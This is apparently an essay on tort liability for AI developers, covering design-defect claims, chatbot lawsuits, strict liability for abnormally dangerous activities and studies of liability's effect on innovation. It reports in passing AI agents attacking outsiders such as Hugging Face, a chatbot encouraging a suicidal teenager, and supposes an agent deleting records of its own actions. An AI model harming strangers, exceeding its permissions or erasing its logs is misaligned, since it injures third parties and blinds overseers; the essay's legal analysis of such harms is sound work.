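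A claimant who offers a competitor's model as the safer alternative faces the same questions about prevention and usefulness, though its price and popularity give a jury some idea of how good a substitute it is. Feasibility is less certain, because the sale of the rival model proves that somebody could build it, but its training methods may be secret. The risk-utility factors in New Jersey's instructions help the claimant because they include whether a substitute product that met the same needs was available, which the claimant can show without knowing how the rival made it.

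There is no safer alternative if every company's models have the same fault. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had tested them without the necessary protection and monitoring. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that all the major laboratories face, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. That argument could be a good defence where the claimant must prove a safer alternative, though it carries limited weight in an ordinary negligence case because a whole industry can be careless.

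Finally, a claimant could argue that the developer should not have released the model at all. Withholding it was plainly feasible and would have prevented the injury, but would have preserved none of the product's usefulness. Courts that apply section 2(b) therefore don't normally accept this argument outside the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. Under New Jersey's risk-utility instruction, jurors still consider whether a careful manufacturer would have sold the product in that form, but the 1987 statute protects a company that had no feasible alternative.

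A proposal to withhold a model from only some users has better prospects. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who died by suicide in April 2026, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified. Adults would lose at most the time an age check takes. The family alleges that ChatGPT had information showing their son's age, which would help them show that the restriction would have worked. A court might treat the restriction as a rule about who may use the product rather than as a design, but the family could still present it as a precaution in a negligence claim.

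### Garcia v. Character Technologies

As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a claimant had proved a reasonable alternative design for an AI model. Judges have been dealing with threshold questions, mainly whether a chatbot is a product.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character A.I., an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her design claim, arguing that software is not a product. In May 2025 the court refused, holding that the app was a product to the extent that her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in it, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

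The court also held that she had adequately alleged a duty of care. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew of the risks, released the app anyway and could control the danger. The court reasoned that, on those facts, they had a duty to reduce the risk or ensure sufficient precautions against it (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). A developer that knows of a danger but has no complete remedy would find it hard to avoid such a duty, though partial precautions might satisfy it.

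These holdings concern what Garcia was entitled to try to prove. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the court did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In July 2025 the company failed to get permission for an early appeal. According to a timeline on swspeech.pages.dev (2026), a settlement was announced on 7 January 2026, so Garcia's evidence will not be tested at trial.

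Even a trial might not have produced a ruling on section 2(b), which requires claimants to prove a reasonable alternative design. The Florida Supreme Court declined to adopt that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2015), an asbestos case. Most of the prominent chatbot lawsuits are in Florida or California, where a claimant can win without proving such a design, so the first court to apply section 2(b) to an AI model may well be in another state.

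Under the distinction between the app and its expressions, a complaint that a chatbot should not have encouraged a boy to die is about what it said, while a complaint that the app had no age check or limit on use is about design. Claimants therefore have a reason to propose simple features around the model, which developers already know how to build. This gives developers less reason to pay for research into why a model encourages a suicidal user to die. The distinction should cause fewer problems when an agent deletes a file or moves money, because the harm comes from an action.

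### Raine and the rulings of 2026

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes design claims in both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). No court seems to have decided the design claims.

The Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, groups *Raine* with other lawsuits about ChatGPT, twelve in all according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that coordination does not address the merits. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore read too much into an administrative step when they take the official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as further evidence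 that courts are willing to accept product claims against AI companies.

Other rulings in 2026 were also preliminary. In April, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a lawsuit to proceed against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The judge held only that a related state court case did not overlap enough to displace the federal one (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026).

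On the same day, a California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account locked because his former girlfriend feared he would use ChatGPT to threaten her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order shows that a court will impose a simple precaution when one person is in danger, but it was temporary, and the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

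People have sued for defamation over false statements by AI models. In July a Delaware judge allowed the commentator Robby Starbuck to sue Google over AI answers that accused him of crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that at this stage Delaware requires only that a claimant's version of the facts be conceivable. Defamation is a practical claim for people like Starbuck because they can argue about what Google published and whether it was at fault without having to design a model that never makes things up.

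The nearest thing to a verdict on the design of such software is a California jury's finding in March 2026 that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young user through negligent design. A judge upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Sharkey notes that claims about missing parental controls and screen-time limits have survived a motion to dismiss in related federal litigation.

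The comparison with AI is imperfect. Engineers can remove endless scrolling from an app without changing the videos, but a language model's training shapes everything it writes. The California state court had also ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, while allowing negligence claims to continue. The jury's verdict therefore offers little guidance on whether strict liability for defective design applies to software.

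AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing answers are unsuitable for product liability (Law360, *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, in lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one" (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The families changed their complaints, and on or shortly before 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

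If the Florida court accepts OpenAI's argument about products, the families will have to rely on negligence. They would then need to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as using a safer design.

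## Court decisions on activities that reasonable care cannot make safe

If a construction company's dynamite wrecks the garage next door, the garage's owner does not have to show that the company was careless or that a safer explosive existed. Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, and anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. If a company proves that it could not have made the activity safe, that proof helps the case for holding it strictly liable. Of the rules American courts already apply, this one comes closest to fitting a known hazard that has no known safeguard.

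### Dynamite in Brooklyn

On 27 November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. She and Robert Davis, whose car was inside, sued over the damage. Neither tried to prove at trial that the contractors had been careless, although New York had required such proof since 1893 unless a blast threw debris onto the property.

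In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), which appears in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, the state's highest court dropped that requirement. The judges of 1893 had feared that strict liability would stop owners from improving their land. Chief Judge Fuld replied that the neighbours wanted the blaster to pay for the damage, not to stop blasting. He saw no reason to refuse, because blasting is dangerous however carefully people do it.

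The *Restatement (Second)* gives six factors, in section 520, for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- a high risk of harm to other people, their land or their belongings
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the activity is for the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

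Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical and emotional harm replaces these with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Judges rather than juries generally decide whether an activity qualifies, so one ruling by a state's highest court could affect every company in the same business.

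### A leaking tank car

The best-known explanation of the doctrine comes from Judge Richard Posner in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). In January 1979 a railway tank car leaked about 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard just outside Chicago. American Cyanamid had made the chemical, leased the car and filled it. The small railroad that ran the yard had to spend $981,022.75 on the clean-up and sued Cyanamid to recover the money. A trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, but Posner's court, a federal appeals court applying Illinois law, reversed.

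Posner began with an 1822 New York case in which a balloonist came down in a vegetable garden and a crowd rushing to rescue him trampled the vegetables. The balloonist had to pay for the damage although he had not been careless, since nobody at the time could choose exactly where a balloon would land. Posner wrote that "the technology of care in ballooning was insufficiently developed".

When more care would not prevent accidents, a negligence rule gives people no reason to try other ways of preventing them. Posner reasoned that strict liability encourages people to experiment with moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it, perhaps even stopping it. For example, he wanted blasters to consider using a wrecking ball instead of explosives.

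Suppose dynamite is $50,000 cheaper than a wrecking ball for demolishing a building, but even careful blasting does an expected $80,000 of damage next door. Under negligence, a careful contractor blasts and saves $50,000. Under strict liability, blasting would leave it $30,000 worse off, so it uses the wrecking ball. Posner's reasoning extends easily to research, which he did not discuss. Under strict liability, the contractor could save up to $50,000 a job by developing an explosive that did no damage next door.

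Posner saw no need for this incentive in the tank car case. Acrylonitrile does not corrode valves, and he concluded that one or more of the companies responsible for the car had been careless. He thought a well-maintained car would almost never leak, so the threat of negligence liability was enough. Rerouting the chemical around cities was also unpromising, because American railway lines meet in large cities and a detour could mean a longer journey on worse track.

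Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, agrees with the result but finds much of the reasoning weak. For example, the railroad could not easily prove the carelessness Posner took for granted. When the case returned to the trial court, Cyanamid offered evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the judge refused to rule for the railroad without a trial. A person injured by an AI agent may also struggle to prove carelessness if the developer, the business that adapted the agent and the user can all blame one another.

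Sykes also points out that a court can examine an activity's location or value under a negligence rule. With the figures above, the court could find that choosing dynamite was unreasonable. If judges are bad at such comparisons, they will be just as bad at deciding whether an activity suits its surroundings or is worth its dangers. The *Restatement (Third)* leaves out both factors.

His most important objection is that victims might be able to avoid the harm more cheaply than the injurer, so danger that remains despite care does not show that the injurer should pay. Strict liability worked well in the 1822 balloon case because nobody would give up a vegetable garden for fear of balloons. But people can choose whether to live beside a rail yard, and full compensation gives them less reason to live elsewhere.

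### Posner's reasoning applied to missing safeguards

When a developer leaves out a known safeguard, Posner's reasoning favours negligence over strict liability. Anthropic's "configuration error" is comparable to poor maintenance of a tank car. Better isolation and monitoring would probably also have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. The best-known AI accidents of 2026 are therefore poor test cases for the doctrine on activities that reasonable care cannot make safe, although they show that the models themselves can be dangerous.

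If somebody could probably find a safeguard at some cost, whether reasonable care can make the activity safe depends on whether a court counts research as part of that care. A court that would call a developer negligent for skipping a cheap experiment has less reason to impose strict liability. But if courts look only at established practices, as Weil expects, the danger remains even when a developer takes all the care the law requires. A developer would struggle to argue both that it had no duty to do the research and that reasonable care would have made its system safe.

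The balloon case is closest to one in which nobody knows whether a safeguard can exist. An AI developer in that position can still build a different kind of system, sell to fewer customers or wait, and strict liability gives it a reason to compare these choices. The developer might also fund research into a safeguard, much as a balloonist who had to pay for every ruined garden might try to invent a way to steer.

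The doctrine does not apply just because a model is unpredictable. If ordinary software can block an agent's irreversible actions until a person approves them, reasonable care may remove most of the danger even though nobody can train the agent to act safely. The argument for strict liability is stronger when an agent needs broad permissions to do its job and remains dangerous after the developer has added every sensible restriction.

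Missing evidence could also justify strict liability. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), gasoline being hauled by truck exploded and killed a motorist. Washington's highest court held the transporter strictly liable, partly because the explosion had destroyed evidence that might have shown whether anyone was careless, and without it the claim would have failed. Posner accepted that this could be a reason for strict liability but preferred to wait for a case in which evidence had been destroyed. Such a case might arise if an AI agent deleted the records of its own actions.

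### Weil's proposal for frontier AI

Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI systems like blasting or keeping a tiger, mainly because these systems are powerful and nobody understands them well enough to make them safe by following best practices. He quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that such practices "are the subject of original scientific research". The letter is good evidence that reasonable care may not be enough, especially because it comes from a developer.

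His proposal would cover only some types of harm. Both versions of the *Restatement* cover harm to people and physical property, so they would probably exclude the purely financial losses caused by an agent that steals identities. Copying Hugging Face's private code is also doubtful as such harm. A fire caused by an agent's attack on a power grid would fit the doctrine much better.

#### Common use

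Developers will probably argue that AI is in common use. *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018) reports that the comments on section 20 treat an activity as common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving. An activity that only one company carries on can also be common if it is pervasive, as with a network of power lines or gas pipes. American courts have treated irrigating crops, displaying fireworks and even transporting hazardous substances as common activities.

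A claimant could reply that many people use AI but very few companies train frontier models. The trial judge in the tank-car case similarly found that shipments made almost daily were uncommon because few people made them. But a popular chatbot looks more like the electricity supply, which few companies provide but most people use. The claimant would do better to describe the activity narrowly, for example as releasing agents that can break into computer systems without human direction.

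Shavell would abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because a dangerous activity does more harm when more people do it. He found no other country that limits strict liability this way, and he says the drafters of the first *Restatement* invented the American rule in 1938. Posner defends the rule on the ground that a very common activity is unlikely to seem highly dangerous or to lack effective precautions. This is a reasonable guess about driving, which people have had a century to make safer, but a poor one about a technology that spread before anyone knew how to control it. Most judges will still apply the requirement as it stands.

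#### Disagreement about the risk

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a judge has no obvious way to decide who is right. Posner had a table of the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the greatest volume, which ranked acrylonitrile as the fifty-third most hazardous. The railroad's lawyer conceded that her argument would also cover the 52 materials ranked above it and quite possibly the 72 below. Judges have no comparable accident record for frontier AI.

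A judge could avoid the argument about catastrophe by focusing on failures that researchers have measured, but that evidence can help either side. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, a clearer instruction cut Astra's attacks on outsiders to one run in 250. A developer would say that a simple precaution had removed nearly all the danger, while a claimant would say that even this rate is too high if each failure could damage a hospital. Posner allowed that a judge may hold a hearing on facts like these, although he found no reported case of a judge doing so.

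#### Harm through users and other companies

Much AI harm involves a user, and under section 20 the only risk that counts is the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. A criminal who jailbreaks a model to run a scam is not taking reasonable care. The doctrine therefore fits deliberate misuse much less well than it fits cases where an agent attacks strangers while carrying out a careful customer's instructions.

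Posner also held that activities, rather than substances, are abnormally dangerous, so a manufacturer does not engage in such an activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in other people's hands. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could rely on this reasoning, but one that runs agents on its own computers is more like the company driving the gasoline truck, because it controls the system while the harm is happening. Posner left open an argument against manufacturers that could feasibly switch to a less dangerous product. That argument could matter for AI developers, since they can often offer a less capable model.

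In AXRP's interview, Weil says a court would have to assess separately the company that trained a model, the one that adapted it and the one that deployed it. Strict liability would apply only to those whose own activity was abnormally dangerous, and the rest would be liable only for negligence.

Sykes's point about victims matters here too. A stranger can do almost nothing about someone else's AI agent, but a hospital can keep backups and fix known weaknesses in its computers. Courts could still give the hospital a reason to take these precautions by reducing the damages it recovers if it was careless, as some courts already do in strict liability cases.

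#### Broad benefits and careful developers

AI's usefulness does not rule out strict liability for the harm it causes. Sykes notes that reservoirs and construction blasting can be enormously valuable, yet courts have imposed strict liability for both. As Fuld said of blasting, making someone pay for an activity's damage is different from forbidding it. A stronger objection to strict liability is that developers collect only part of AI's benefits, but that is a reason to subsidise those benefits.

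Somebody bears the harm that remains despite reasonable care, whether or not the developer has to pay for it, and the strangers an agent injures took no part in the decision to release it. Some people still think it unfair to make a careful developer pay for that harm.

Chemical companies warned Judge Posner that strict liability would devastate their industry. He answered that if care prevents nearly all spills, liability for the remaining spills should raise insurance rates only slightly. The same reply could be given to AI developers who say their systems are safe, but it is less persuasive for them because insurers charge heavily for risks they can't measure, and a safe developer might still face expensive lawsuits over harm it did not cause.

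On balance, Weil has a good argument for a narrow category of systems, autonomous agents that can do serious physical harm to strangers and that remain dangerous after reasonable restrictions. It is much weaker for AI development as a whole. Even for these agents, a judge who follows section 20 could easily reject the claim because AI is in common use.

### The lawsuits so far

As of late November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether AI development is abnormally dangerous, and the prominent lawsuits do not seem to raise the question. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Its ten claims include strict liability, but National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) describes that as a claim about a defective product.

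California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of how OpenAI tested its models. This accuses OpenAI of carelessness, which Posner would have courts handle under negligence law.

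Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. That reply would be more useful to a claimant seeking strict liability, because if every leading developer has the problem, it may well persist despite reasonable care. The claimant could also allege that OpenAI was careless, just as the railroad made both claims against Cyanamid.

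## Studies of other industries: what liability did to research and innovation

Makers of medical devices, vaccines and small aircraft have faced waves of lawsuits, and economists have measured how the companies responded. The results can look contradictory, partly because the studies measure different things. Liability may change how much research a company does, how much of that research is about safety, which products it sells and how many people get hurt. For example, a company can prevent accidents by withdrawing a dangerous device without learning how to build a safer one. A company that expands its laboratory may spend all the extra money on increasing its products' speed.

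The studies also compare more liability with less, rather than strict liability with negligence, so they test the economists' models only indirectly.

### Total research

In 1993 the economists Viscusi and Moore compared the product liability costs of large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s with their research spending. Companies with higher liability costs generally did more research. At the average level of cost, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 per cent, so a company that would otherwise have spent $100 million would have spent about $115 million. At very high levels, companies with higher liability costs did less research.

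The link was stronger for research into products than for research into ways of making them. That fits the law on design defects, which concerns what a company sells. But Viscusi and Moore compared different companies over a few years, and a company may have high liability costs because its business is dangerous and a large research budget because its business changes quickly. Their figures also cover research of every kind, so we can't tell how much of the extra 15 per cent was spent on safety.

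When Galasso and Luo wrote *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), more than twenty years later, they knew of no other statistical study of liability and innovation. They have since become the main researchers on the subject. For this paper they used changes in state law instead of differences between companies. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states introduced or removed caps on damages for pain and suffering, which limit what a patient can win from a careless doctor. Galasso and Luo counted medical instrument patents by inventors in each state, and compared the change in states that altered their law with the change in states that did not. A cap reduced patents by roughly 14 per cent, or about four a year in a typical state.

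The caps mainly affected doctors, who use the devices, because federal law already shielded many device makers from state-law claims. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes a bad outcome less likely. Suppose a new monitor costs a surgeon $40 more per operation than it is worth to patients, but saves the surgeon $60 in expected malpractice costs. The surgeon will buy it, but if a cap halves the saving to $30, the surgeon won't, and the inventor loses a customer.

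Several of their results support this explanation. The fall in patents was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry or optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall. The effect came mostly from inventors in the state that passed the cap, which is more puzzling because device makers can sell across the country. Galasso and Luo attribute much of this to practising doctors, who invent many devices and respond to the law where they work.

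A business that is liable for its AI agent's actions should likewise be willing to pay more for a safer agent, which would give the developer a reason to do research even if nobody could sue the developer. The evidence is weaker for breakthroughs. Galasso and Luo ranked patents by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of importance, and found no significant effect on the top or bottom fifth. The published version (Galasso and Luo 2017) reports the same pattern. More patents also don't necessarily benefit society. In the example, the monitor was never worth its price to patients, so society loses nothing when the surgeon stops buying it.

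### Suppliers that leave the market

In the study of caps, less liability led to less innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a case in which more liability also reduced innovation.

Around 1990, serious problems appeared with implants for the jaw joint. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had the money to pay. Large chemical companies had usually been willing to supply device makers, while warning them that they were responsible for testing their implants. After a maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt and patients sued its suppliers, more and more of these companies stopped selling materials for any kind of implant.

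In an earlier version of the study, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could have put off patients and inventors directly. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to those for other devices. In one less precise estimate, applications to the Food and Drug Administration to sell high-risk implants fell by about half.

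A loss of interest in implants could also have caused the decline. To check, Galasso and Luo looked at foreign inventors, who faced the same demand from patients but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patents by American inventors fell significantly relative to patents by foreign inventors. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patents gradually recovered after four or five years. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that the loss of suppliers held back innovation.

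The suppliers' own research, measured by patents for the polymers used in implants, did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for these materials. A supplier that earns $1 million a year from implant makers and expects $5 million a year in lawsuits will stop selling to them. It has little reason to look for a safer implant, which it does not design and may not know how to improve.

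Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused, so the net loss could be smaller.

They think something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where harm is hard to predict and many start-ups would go bankrupt before paying large damages. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of small companies' products could easily become the only defendant worth suing, as DuPont was. But it would be much better placed than DuPont to respond with research, because it trained the model and can change how it behaves. It also can't abandon AI the way DuPont could abandon implants. It is more likely to withdraw from a small and risky use, such as giving medical advice, and the companies that had built products for that use would then lose their supplier, as the implant makers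 did.

### Vaccines and the 1986 compensation scheme

Vaccine makers left the market too. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) rose from 4 to 73, and the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986 only two companies still made that vaccine for the American market. The polio vaccine and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella each had one maker. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason companies left, because production costs were also rising and vaccines brought in little money compared with other drugs.

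Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax on every dose pays for a fund that compensates people for unavoidable injuries from childhood vaccines. The tax ranged from 6 cents a dose for diphtheria and tetanus to $4.56 when the vaccine also covered pertussis. Manufacturers no longer owe damages for unavoidable injuries, but people can still sue over an avoidable injury if the manufacturer was negligent.

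If the economic models are right, manufacturers would then have less reason to look for safer vaccines. But a company that had expected ruinous lawsuits might now think vaccines worth developing.

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied the Act together with two policies that increased demand for vaccines. One was a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and the other was a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccination. She compared clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases these policies covered with trials for 26 other diseases from 1983 to 1999. The covered diseases had averaged 0.5 new trials a year each, and the policies added about 1.2 more, which she describes as a 2.5-fold increase.

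Other researchers often cite that figure, but it is an average over all three policies. Her data for the vaccines that the 1986 Act covered are much more mixed:

| Disease | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the 26 other diseases | 0.1 | 0.6 |

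Trials for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella grew less than the average for diseases that none of the policies covered. The first two rows probably also overlap, because Finkelstein generally counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease.

Kim and colleagues examined the 1986 Act separately, using data up to 1995. They estimate that it raised production by about 4 million doses a year for each type of vaccine it covered. They found no clear effect on trials, although more generous Medicare coverage did increase them. Their comparison group includes separate vaccines for measles, mumps, rubella and pertussis, which they treat as outside the Act, whereas Finkelstein treats the Act as covering vaccines against these diseases. If she is right, some of the comparison vaccines also benefited, and the estimates would understate the Act's effect.

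So the Act probably helped keep vaccines available, but the evidence that it increased research is weak. There is also no sign that research fell after manufacturers stopped paying for unavoidable injuries, as it should have if fear of those payments had motivated the research.

Finkelstein thinks most of the research that followed the Act was wasteful, because very good vaccines already existed for three of the four groups of diseases. The exception seems to be pertussis, for which the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had seen good prospects for a better vaccine. Pertussis trials went from none in 1987 to five in 1988. Companies can't invent vaccines that quickly, and Finkelstein suggests they already had candidates that had not seemed worth the cost of a trial.

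She found no clear increase in patents or animal trials, which come earlier in vaccine development. This could mean that the prospect of profit brings existing ideas to market without producing new science. If so, a company with no existing safeguard would respond to liability much less than a company that has one. But the result is far from certain. Her best estimate was that the policies added about 0.2 company patents a year for each disease, compared with an average of 0.27, and the margin of error included both no effect and a very large one.

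### Research aimed at safety

The best evidence on safety itself comes from mass lawsuits over medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; journal version 2026) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. For each company and type of device, the study recorded whether the company was facing a mass lawsuit and whether it applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new product.

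While a company was being sued over a device, the chance that it would apply to sell a new device of the same type in a given year fell from 37 per cent to roughly 22 per cent, a drop of about 40 per cent. Applications from rivals selling the same type of device also fell, but by less. Applications for other types of device did not fall, and patenting did not slow. The defendants' applications recovered by about the second year after the lawsuit ended.

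The companies seem to have kept inventing but waited to sell the results. One reason is that a new design can help prove that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. The typical mass lawsuit lasted about seven years, a long time for patients to wait for an improvement. An AI developer could likewise worry about adding a safeguard while people are suing over its absence.

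Despite the delay, Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced during and after a lawsuit were safer than earlier ones. Reports of problems with the newer devices were less likely to involve deaths and injuries. They also searched the text of patents and found evidence that more of them concerned safety. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that liability leads companies to do safety research.

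This evidence does not prove that lawsuits made later devices safer. Lawyers tend to sue over unusually dangerous devices, and the successor to such a device will often be safer even if nobody sues. Companies and doctors might also have learned from the injuries themselves. There is stronger evidence for the fall in applications, although the estimated fall halves when Galasso and Luo compare only very similar devices from the same company.

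Galasso and Luo used a quirk in how device problems were reported to separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of dangerous products. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let makers of about 100 types of device file some problem reports in a database that the public could not see, which received 5.8 million reports. Public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but additional hidden reports did not. With this difference, and a 2008 Supreme Court decision that protected the most strictly reviewed devices from many state claims, they confirmed that lawsuits themselves reduced the number of new products.

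The hidden database also shows how much liability depends on people finding out about injuries. That supports the case for making AI developers keep and disclose records of what their agents do.

Publicity can sometimes encourage safety research too. Galasso and Luo cite their own 2021 finding that press coverage of CT scanner accidents led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduce patients' exposure to radiation. Those manufacturers knew exactly what they had to reduce and could measure it. AI developers are in a similar position only with failures they can already measure.

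An experiment suggests one way liability could hold back a new safeguard. Viscusi found that judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A developer that replaced a crude but familiar filter with a better, less predictable safeguard might reasonably fear the same reaction after an accident.

### What patents miss

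Patents are a convenient measure of innovation because governments publish them with dates, addresses and descriptions, but they reflect safety research poorly. The reasons for this apply even more to AI than to medicine.

In an ordinary patent count, a more powerful surgical laser counts the same as one that shuts itself off before it burns the patient. Researchers can search patents for words about safety, as Galasso and Luo did, but many safety improvements are part of a general redesign that an inventor would describe in other terms.

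Much safety research also produces nothing to patent. When scientists discovered that tetracycline stained children's teeth, the useful result was a warning. Failed research produces no patents either, and anyone looking for a safeguard that may not exist should expect to fail often. If liability doubled companies' spending on such a search and nobody found anything, the patent count would not change.

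Even successful research may not appear in patent records. Finkelstein notes that companies patent relatively little of their successful basic research on vaccines. An AI developer that finds a better training method can keep it secret, or publish it without a patent so that others will adopt it. A patent count could easily miss every remedy that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found. Spending on safety research and the test results of successive models would be better evidence of how AI developers respond to liability.

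### Accidents

The purpose of safety research is to reduce accidents, but accident figures can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that research, as two studies of small aircraft illustrate.

American manufacturers used to be liable for accidents in planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress ended this liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the age limit to study how accidents changed when manufacturers were no longer liable. Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent.

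The manufacturers had not improved these planes, which had left their factories long before. Helland and Tabarrok conclude that owners and pilots became more careful because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay for a crash. According to their findings, as quoted in Mother Jones (2013), owners retired older aircraft, made fewer flights at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Much of the improvement came from modest reductions in flying and changes in the kind of flying people did.

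This is good evidence that a manufacturer's liability can make customers careless, and a business that uses an AI agent might supervise it less if the developer paid for every mistake. It doesn't show how liability affects research, because a manufacturer can't redesign a plane that is already thirty years old. The result also depends on the pilot having some control over the danger, and a stranger harmed by an AI agent doesn't have that control.

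Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, looked at the years before the 1994 law. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and they blame this for a 90 per cent fall in sales of new small aircraft. Owners kept flying their old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

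Fuel prices, interest rates and a good supply of used planes could also have reduced sales, so liability may have mattered less than Nelson and Drews claim. But their account shows how liability could cause accidents even if it made each new design safer. A manufacturer that has to pay for accidents in its old planes may raise the price of new ones, and people who can't afford a new plane may keep flying an older, less safe one.

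AI developers could face a version of this problem. In most of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had withheld Astra for fear of lawsuits, customers might have kept using Sol and been less safe by those measures. A developer can prevent this more easily than an aircraft manufacturer can, because it can withdraw the old model, unless people have already downloaded it.

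### Differences between AI and these industries

The companies in these studies mostly injured their own customers or their customers' patients. A hospital can switch to another company's device, but strangers harmed by an AI agent can't put that kind of pressure on its developer. Device makers may therefore have responded more strongly to lawsuits than AI developers would to liability alone for harming strangers.

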